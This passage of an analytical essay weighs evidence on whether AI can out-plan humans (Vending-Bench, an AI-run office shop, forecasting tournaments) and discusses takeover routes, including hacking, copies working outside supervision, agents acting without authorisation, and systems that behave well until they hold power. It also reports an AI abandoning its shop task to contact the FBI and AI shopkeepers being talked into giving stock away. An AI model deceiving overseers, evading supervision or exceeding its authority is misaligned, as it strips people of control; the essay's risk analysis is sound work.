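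Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simpler simulation called Vending-Bench in 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The only human to try it finished with $844 after a five-hour session. The model's worst run ended below $500, and in one run it stopped trading and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A human shopkeeper would probably earn less than the model did in its best runs but would be unlikely to fail in that way.

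A second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Pro, ended with about $5,500. Newer models have beaten that, but Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make about $63,000, which suggests that the early scores were far below what is possible.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and the shop lost money. A second trial, with newer models and better tools, mostly made a profit. Then journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* got a similar AI-run shop to give away its stock. The customers took advantage of the shops for fun, which made them harder to deal with than ordinary customers and more like real opponents. No human shopkeeper faced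 the same customers, so the trials can't show how much better a person would have done.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting provides the best comparisons between AI and humans. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event, such as a ceasefire before June, and organisers later score the estimate against what happened. Because nobody knows the outcome at the time of the forecast, a model can't have memorised it.

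In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Earlier AI leads had come on questions generated from data such as share prices, which mostly require looking things up.

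The institute admits that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes this estimate in *Not So Fast*. It adds that the superforecasters updated their forecasts little and worked largely alone, although its own research shows that teams beat individuals. It also suspects that some AI systems just copy market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), writing on a forum, found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters clearly beat the market prices they were given. These forecasters included the superforecasters, so the finding doesn't show that humans are better.

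On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup, a forecasting competition on the website Metaculus, had hundreds of entrants and ran for about four months. AI systems also came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning system, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. The humans in the cup weren't necessarily the world's best. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such placings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

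Metaculus also runs a stricter test. Ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", whom it chose for their records, get three days for each question. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss them, and the bots can't see any of it. The bots answer in the last hour and a half. To choose a bot team fairly, Metaculus takes the ten that did best on other questions. It then combines each side's forecasts into one and compares them. On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

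score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts each average score into an example in which the Pros had said 70 percent:

| Period | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when the Pros say 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
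| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is almost a tie. The gap between the bots and the Pros nearly closed in a year. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models would pass the Pros by mid-2027. Combining all 274 bots into one team didn't help, as the team scored −12.08. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

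### Has the prediction about forecasting failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

The prediction has held so far. The bots have matched the Metaculus Pros, a trained team, but have not surpassed them. In the spring test, the margin of error ranged from −4.87 to 2.37, so a large lead for the bots was very unlikely. The test is an imperfect check on the prediction because it mixed geopolitics with questions on topics such as petrol prices and car deliveries. The Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence against the prediction than the headlines suggested, because it compared individuals, not all of whom had to qualify.

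Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, bet against Narayanan and Kapoor, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI by the end of November 2026. This target is easier because it leaves out teams. In the summer test, the best bot finished ahead of six of the ten Pros, a narrow majority. But the top result among hundreds of bots will be partly due to luck, and human forecasters now often use AI for research, so neither side can claim a clear win.

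The reasoning behind the prediction, that people are already close to the limit set by chance, is in more doubt than the prediction itself. AI should level off at about the human level if people are near that limit, but otherwise it should match them briefly and then move ahead. Either case would produce a tie in 2026, and the change between spring and summer was too small to show which is happening.

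Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting accuracy is close to its limit. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent on American football games and film box office revenue. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes sport hard to predict. He compares Brier scores, which square the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 80 percent for something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Smart forecasters improved on guessing by about 0.04 in the sports data but by 0.13 on Metaculus, so forecasters could learn more about world events than the sports results suggested.

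Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 percent, but he expects the practical gains to be modest. He roughly estimates that when a good prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to something that later happens, the best possible AI would give it 54 to 62 percent on average. The estimates rest on analogies with chess and with past improvements in forecasting, and he calls some of the arithmetic "napkin-math". If he is roughly right, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the limit, but even the best possible AI would still be uncertain about what will happen.

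An AI forecaster that is only as accurate as humans can also be much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an organisation could afford to forecast the result of every decision it makes. Some developers have bet on their systems' forecasts, and one turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but losing bets are less likely to be reported. Another company's portfolio had grown by 6 percent since June, which is a good return but not a superhuman one.

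### What a forecast leaves out

Planning requires conditional forecasts, which differ from the ones in tournaments. A planner has to know, for example, what would happen if she cut prices, or if she cut them and a rival did the same. About a year before Alexander wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

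Cause and effect is harder still. If the economy tends to be weak after a party wins an election, the party might have caused the weakness, or voters might have chosen that party because the economy was already failing. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

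Long-range forecasts are the most relevant to Barak and Edelman's argument, and the hardest to check. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a commercial system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7 percent, which nobody can score until 2040. The Metaculus results all concern events within a few months, so they show that AI has caught up at short range, as Barak and Edelman would have expected, but they don't test the long-range claim.

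METR's "time horizon" measures how long a piece of work an AI system can finish, so it doesn't fill this gap. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system with a time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Fixing a bug doesn't require anticipating a rival who changes plans in response, as competing in business does. Barak and Edelman would also count most of these tasks as short-horizon work, however many hours they take, because someone can check the result straight away.

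### A test of strategic advantage

A proper test would look like Barak and Edelman's thought experiment. Researchers would set up pairs of small firms in the same market, one run by a human and the other by an AI. Both would start with the same money, staff, data and legal permissions, and the human could use AI tools for anything except the final decisions. Customers and suppliers would be real. The two firms could poach each other's customers, form alliances and bluff.

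The contest would have to last for months, so that plans had time to work and people had time to learn the machine's weaknesses. One Go program was far stronger than any human in normal play and would have looked unbeatable in a short match. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against it with a trick that another program had found by searching for flaws.

The trial would also need about 200 pairs of firms to have a good chance of telling the AI's skill from luck, if the AI really won 60 percent of such contests. Some of the AI managers should work at human speed, as the slowed chatbot did in the persuasion experiments, so that researchers could separate better judgment from faster reactions. Nobody has published a trial like this, and funding 400 firms for half a year or more would cost far more than a forecasting tournament.

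## Whether the definition settles the danger

Until someone runs a trial like that, much of the case for worrying rests on the argument from species. Its conclusion, that AI will dominate humans, follows only if "more intelligent" means the same thing in both premises. If the meaning changes, the argument commits what logicians call equivocation. A textbook example is the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and so no feathers are dark.

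### Four meanings of "more intelligent"

| Meaning | "Humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent" | "AI will be more intelligent than humans" |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher on tests | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Learns new skills more efficiently | Plausible | Open |
| Achieves goals in more environments | Plausible for humanity, doubtful for one person alone | Plausible against one person, open against humanity |
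| Has more power | True, but empty | Assumes the conclusion |

GPT-5 has already received full marks for mathematics and reading on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. But test scores don't explain human dominance well, since toddlers only matched chimpanzees on physical puzzles.

Learning ability explains it better, because children learn from others what no child could invent. It is less clear that machines will learn more efficiently than people. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Scott Alexander and his co-authors, uses this comparison to argue that no law of nature makes learning slow. They see no reason for machines to stay less efficient than people, or to stop at the human level. That is a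 fair reply to the claim that machines can't catch up, but it isn't evidence that they have.

If "more intelligent" means "more powerful", the first premise amounts only to the claim that humans dominate because they dominate, and the second restates the conclusion.

Defining intelligence as goal achievement comes closest to supporting both premises, but "humans" means different things in each. Humanity as a whole gets what it wants in an enormous range of circumstances, whereas Franklin's crew starved where the Netsilik had lived for centuries. So the first premise is about humanity with its tools and institutions, while people usually defend the second by comparing a machine with one person. Grace similarly objects to using an individual's mental capacity as the bar for matching the power of humans in general. If both premises are about humanity, the second may still be true, but no definition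 can establish it, because it becomes a prediction that AI systems will together be better at reaching goals than eight billion people who have AI tools of their own.

The argument must also assume that greater intelligence can overcome a weak starting position. Grace imagines Charlotte, who is cleverer than David but has less of everything else, and asks why Charlotte's share of control should grow. Human history offers some support, since our ancestors rose from small numbers and simple spears. But their rise took tens of thousands of years, and their rivals couldn't understand what they were planning.

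### Superintelligence defined by its effects

People who expect a great deal from superintelligence sometimes define it by the results they expect. Some people on AI safety forums argue that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doesn't really believe in superintelligence, although he expects machines smarter than Nobel Prize winners. They mean that he doesn't expect intelligence beyond the human level to bring vast extra power to steer the world, such as the ability to master nanotechnology in much less than two decades.

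Under a stricter version of this view, a superintelligence with good values would create a utopia directly, and one without goals of its own could at least explain how to build a superintelligence with good values. A machine that can do neither is not a superintelligence. The test case almost certainly fails this standard, because creating a utopia would require getting a great many people to agree.

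Amodei's view depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force that gains little by recruiting more pilots because it has no spare planes. He wants people to ask what similarly runs short when intelligence is plentiful. In medicine, for example, someone still has to run the experiments and get drugs past the regulators. He expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits over time, but not the laws of physics.

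Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for experiments and trials. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast cuts the total to just over eight years, and one that thinks a million times as fast does hardly any better. But if the machine also chooses its experiments so well that half of them become unnecessary, the total falls to about four years. Amodei's critics expect large savings of this second kind. They point out that human abilities vary widely even though all human brains run on about 20 watts, so it would be odd if the benefits of intelligence ran out just above the best human. One reply is that some facts, such as what a dog is, can't be deduced from physics alone, however clever the machine.

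This is a real disagreement about laboratories and factories, and defining superintelligence by its effects hides it. If a machine counts as superintelligent only when it transforms the world, then "a superintelligence would transform the world" is true by definition. Anyone applying the word to a new machine must first work out how much its intelligence would achieve, which was the original question.

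Failing to meet such a definition doesn't make a machine safe either. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei defines the AI that worries him as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and engineering. He says it can also work on its own for weeks, order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skilfully than the most capable humans. That makes it more capable with people than the test case, though well short of a utopia machine. His critics wouldn't call it superintelligent, but Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks a "country of geniuses in a data center" may be the most serious national security threat in a century.

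### Asking about power instead

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power rather than intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that nobody can place species on a single scale of intelligence, and that nobody needs to. Modern humans differ little biologically from their remote ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, in a sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

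Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control in two steps. AI systems first become more capable and so gain more power, and people then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping very capable systems from gaining power, and so concentrate on giving those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining the power, mostly with methods from ordinary engineering and computer security. For example, the principle of least privilege limits a system to the access its job requires, and a circuit breaker shuts a system down automatically if it crosses a safety limit.

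*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of the argument, adds that a long causal chain connects more capable AI to its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. On this view, the danger from the system in the test case depends much more on how it is deployed, including whether it has a bank account, than on what anyone calls it.

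Alexander and his co-authors think that dropping the word makes things less clear. Their favourite response is a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues use the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. They ask whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight, and whether a person standing on a train is larger than the train. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person without settling these questions. Similarly, according to the AI Futures Project reply, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about both.

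The parody is effective against the claim that comparisons of intelligence are always meaningless. But the test case is more like the snake than the jumbo jet, enormous in one direction and ordinary in another, so we need to know its size in each direction to predict what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem. They can't predict whether a system will gain power just by knowing what it has access to, because a system that finds flaws in software can get around its permissions and one that writes poetry can't. They also need to know its capabilities in some detail, which is what people were trying to summarise with the word "intelligence".

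The two sides also disagree about how long ordinary controls would keep working. In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that they are useful while AI is close to the human level. To explain why they might fail beyond that level, it borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password stops not-Mossad but is useless against Mossad, so spy agencies also check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The test case would be like a Mossad that could break almost any lock but was no better at recruiting informants than a competent case officer, though real spy agencies achieve a great deal with such officers.

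### The risk without the word "intelligence"

The danger can be put in four plain statements:

- Developers will build AI systems that can do much of the work by which people run and defend their societies.
- Some of those systems, or the people who direct them, will have aims that would badly harm everyone else.
- They will get the access, money and equipment they need to act.
- Nobody will be able to stop them in time or undo the damage.

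Someone who thinks there is no danger has to reject at least one of these statements. Ball rejects the third, saying that too many of the steps to world domination require capital. Narayanan and Kapoor also concentrate on the third, and Grace has doubts about several. People who argue over Amodei's beliefs mostly disagree about how much the work described in the first statement would achieve. None of them has to decide whether the test case is superintelligent.

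### Turning one strength into others

Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough to allow complete world domination. This is different from out-planning an opponent who has equal resources, because it depends on what everyone else has. A weaker system with no comparable rivals might have this advantage when a brilliant system with equal rivals would not. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had few bombs, and it is doubtful that they would have been enough for world domination.

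The system in the test case might gain such a lead from technology alone, or it might use its engineering skill to acquire the abilities it lacks. Of Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers, technology research is the one it comes closest to having. The others differ in how easily an engineer could reach them:

| Superpower | What it offers | Can engineering skill supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A better version of the system | Probably, given chips and permission to train models |
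| Hacking | Stolen money, data and computers | Probably, since finding flaws in software is technical work |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys services and influence | Partly, but someone has to own the firm and find customers |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers and extra permissions | Perhaps, with enough practice on people |
| Strategizing | Plans that succeed against opponents | Uncertain, because long plans take years to test |

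The persuasion experiments support the fourth row. Developers made chatbots more persuasive with extra training, and the slowed chatbot gained an advantage over champion debaters when researchers removed the limits on its speed. A system that could train its own successor could presumably make the same changes. Strategy is harder to improve because the results of a ten-year plan take ten years to arrive. Simulations would help only if they resembled the world closely enough.

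So the claim is plausible for most of the list, and a machine as lopsided as the test case might not stay that way for long if anyone let it work on itself. But nearly every route uses something that people currently control, such as chips, customers or volunteers to practise on. Hacking is the exception, because its purpose is to get things without permission. A single copy of the system might also fall well short of what Bostrom calls a superpower, which requires outdoing everyone else combined.

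### Technical help for people who mean harm

The system could do harm without gaining new abilities if people misused the ones it has. Grace's objection that AI systems may lack affordances, such as legal rights, wages or public office, barely applies to misuse. The user already has a credit card and can rent a laboratory, so the system only has to supply the skill the user lacks.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to work well, because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A persuasive email could be for marketing or for phishing, which is tricking people into revealing things like passwords, and the request alone doesn't establish which. They would rely mainly on other defences, such as email filters and screening people who try to buy the materials for a biological weapon. They also want defenders to have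 powerful AI. Google, for example, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software before attackers do.

This is a good reply for phishing and probably for much of hacking, because software companies can release a fix in a day. It is weaker for biology. A system that can design a new pathogen in an afternoon may design the vaccine just as quickly, but people still have to make billions of doses and administer them. Screening also works only if every supplier does it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. That is reasonable for an essay, but it excludes the users with the most affordances. A government with the system in the test case would have factories, soldiers and legal authority, and it wouldn't need the system to persuade anyone.

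### Many fast copies with their own aims

If instead the system itself has bad aims, Grace thinks the outcome depends partly on how much mental work AI systems do in total. Slightly more than one von Neumann's work would probably be too little for a takeover, while the work of a million human civilizations would probably be enough. It also matters how much of that work the systems could devote to their own aims. A million copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person, would do the work of 50 million people. If one thousandth of that work escaped supervision, it would equal the work of 50,000 people, about as many as a large company employs.

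The objection from affordances is much stronger here. Grace expects people to own the systems and sell their work, so the profits would go to the owners. Suppose AI systems began with a thousandth as much wealth as people, and theirs grew by 20 percent a year while people's grew by 3 percent. They would catch up after

years = ln(1,000) / ln(1.20 / 1.03) ≈ 45

If the owners kept all the profits, the systems would never catch up. Even in the first case, people would have decades to notice and respond.

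One reply is that systems could get affordances in other ways. They could steal them, and METR has already reported that hundreds of AI agents acted together without authorisation. They could also slip their own aims into their work, as in Grace's example of an AI that writes good advertisements that slightly further its goals. Owners have a reason to grant affordances too, since an AI that orders supplies is more useful with a company card. Grace also imagines systems that win people over by claiming to be an oppressed minority. That might not take superhuman persuasion, since human campaigners have won rights for many groups that had none.

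Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system would have to prove itself on small jobs before anyone trusted it with big ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Such trials should catch a clumsy system, but a system that behaved well until it had power would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and say defenders have advantages, including the ability to examine a system's internals.

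The test case might deceive only as well as a skilled person, but that can be enough to make it dangerous. Kim Philby rose to senior posts in British intelligence while he was spying for Moscow. Unlike Philby's colleagues, developers can examine the internal workings of the model they are judging, but how much this helps depends on how well they can interpret what they find.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out the impact. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold. In its reply, the AI Futures Project doubts that the two kinds of risk are so different, since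 skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war have differed tenfold. It also points out that some people dismissed a pandemic as speculative in early 2020. The AI Futures Project is right that being unsure about a danger is no reason to ignore it. But its reply doesn't show how large this danger is, and neither side has a reliable way to calculate it.

### Authority handed over bit by bit

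*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any system seizing it. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies partly because they need workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, both would have less reason to care what people wanted. Each step could look sensible. A firm might replace its analysts because the machine is cheaper, then let the machine choose suppliers because the managers no longer understand the analysis. If people lost influence in one area, they would be more likely to lose it in another, since companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suited them.

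AI systems could be dangerous without having rights, wages or office, because people could keep all the offices and approve whatever the machines recommended. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They write that a person who has to approve every AI decision usually either approves them without real scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits and automatic monitoring, and predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI.

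They also expect companies that control AI poorly to lose out in the market. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then closed. But this market pressure protects people only against AI that works badly. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the better AI works, the faster people hand things over to it.

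How fast this would happen is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that the pace depends on the keenest users, and that individuals often don't wait for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures show that people consult AI a lot, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion has not given up any authority.

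A weakness of the argument is that, while people still have power, voters who saw what was coming could tax AI companies, keep certain decisions for humans and share out the profits. Norway has stayed democratic even though its government gets a lot of money from oil and so depends less on taxing its people's work. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and several other oil states are not democratic.

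Narayanan and Kapoor also take gradual harms seriously. They say that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power become far more important than catastrophic risks, though they think these problems are unlikely to threaten human existence. They therefore disagree with Kulveit and colleagues more about how far such a process would go than about whether it could begin. The process would require only systems that did most jobs well and cheaply enough, not systems that could out-persuade or out-plan anyone, or that had the test case's brilliance in science.

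### Thresholds instead of definitions

AI companies have had to decide when a model needs extra safeguards, and they have mostly done so without defining superintelligence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 edition, tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model, and while it is still developing a "Critical" one.

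The system in the test case would probably reach the top level in all three, since each is a kind of science or engineering. Its ordinary social skills would not lower its rating. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which measures how complete a mind is, the framework assesses whether any one ability is dangerous.

The first edition of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. It would have rated a model "Critical" if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't outperform trained people at a similar task. The 2025 edition dropped the category and left persuasion to other rules, such as limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

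The evidence partly supports that decision. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the change in people's opinions disappeared within months, so mass persuasion about policy may be neither immediate nor permanent. But a guard who is persuaded to hand over a password does so in a moment, and a later change of mind can't undo the disclosure. Google DeepMind made the opposite decision in September 2025 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A shared definition of superintelligence would not have settled the two companies' disagreement, which was about a particular danger.

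Thresholds have gaps too, because they apply to a model's capabilities, while the harm also depends on how many copies run and what their owners let them do. *Gradual Disempowerment* points to a bigger gap, which is that people could hand control to thousands of systems that each stayed below every threshold.

### How AI would differ from firms, states and earlier technologies

Grace, who challenged people to say how AI differs from corporations, suggests a few answers herself. One is that corporations are made up of people and so can be somewhat reined in.

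The most important answer seems to be that firms, armies and weapons have always needed the cooperation of many people, who have sometimes refused. A company's engineers can refuse to fake a safety test, or tell a journalist about it. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Nuclear weapons are more destructive than any company, but people have to build, guard, aim and launch them.

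If AI could do the work of people who might refuse orders, an owner could run a factory or an army with hardly any people, and a system with aims of its own would need less human cooperation. Machines might refuse orders too, but only if their developers had trained them to, and copies of one model would tend to respond the same way. Replacing a soldier or an accountant doesn't require genius. The system in the test case, which handles people about as well as an experienced professional, could already fill many of the jobs in which people have been able to refuse orders.
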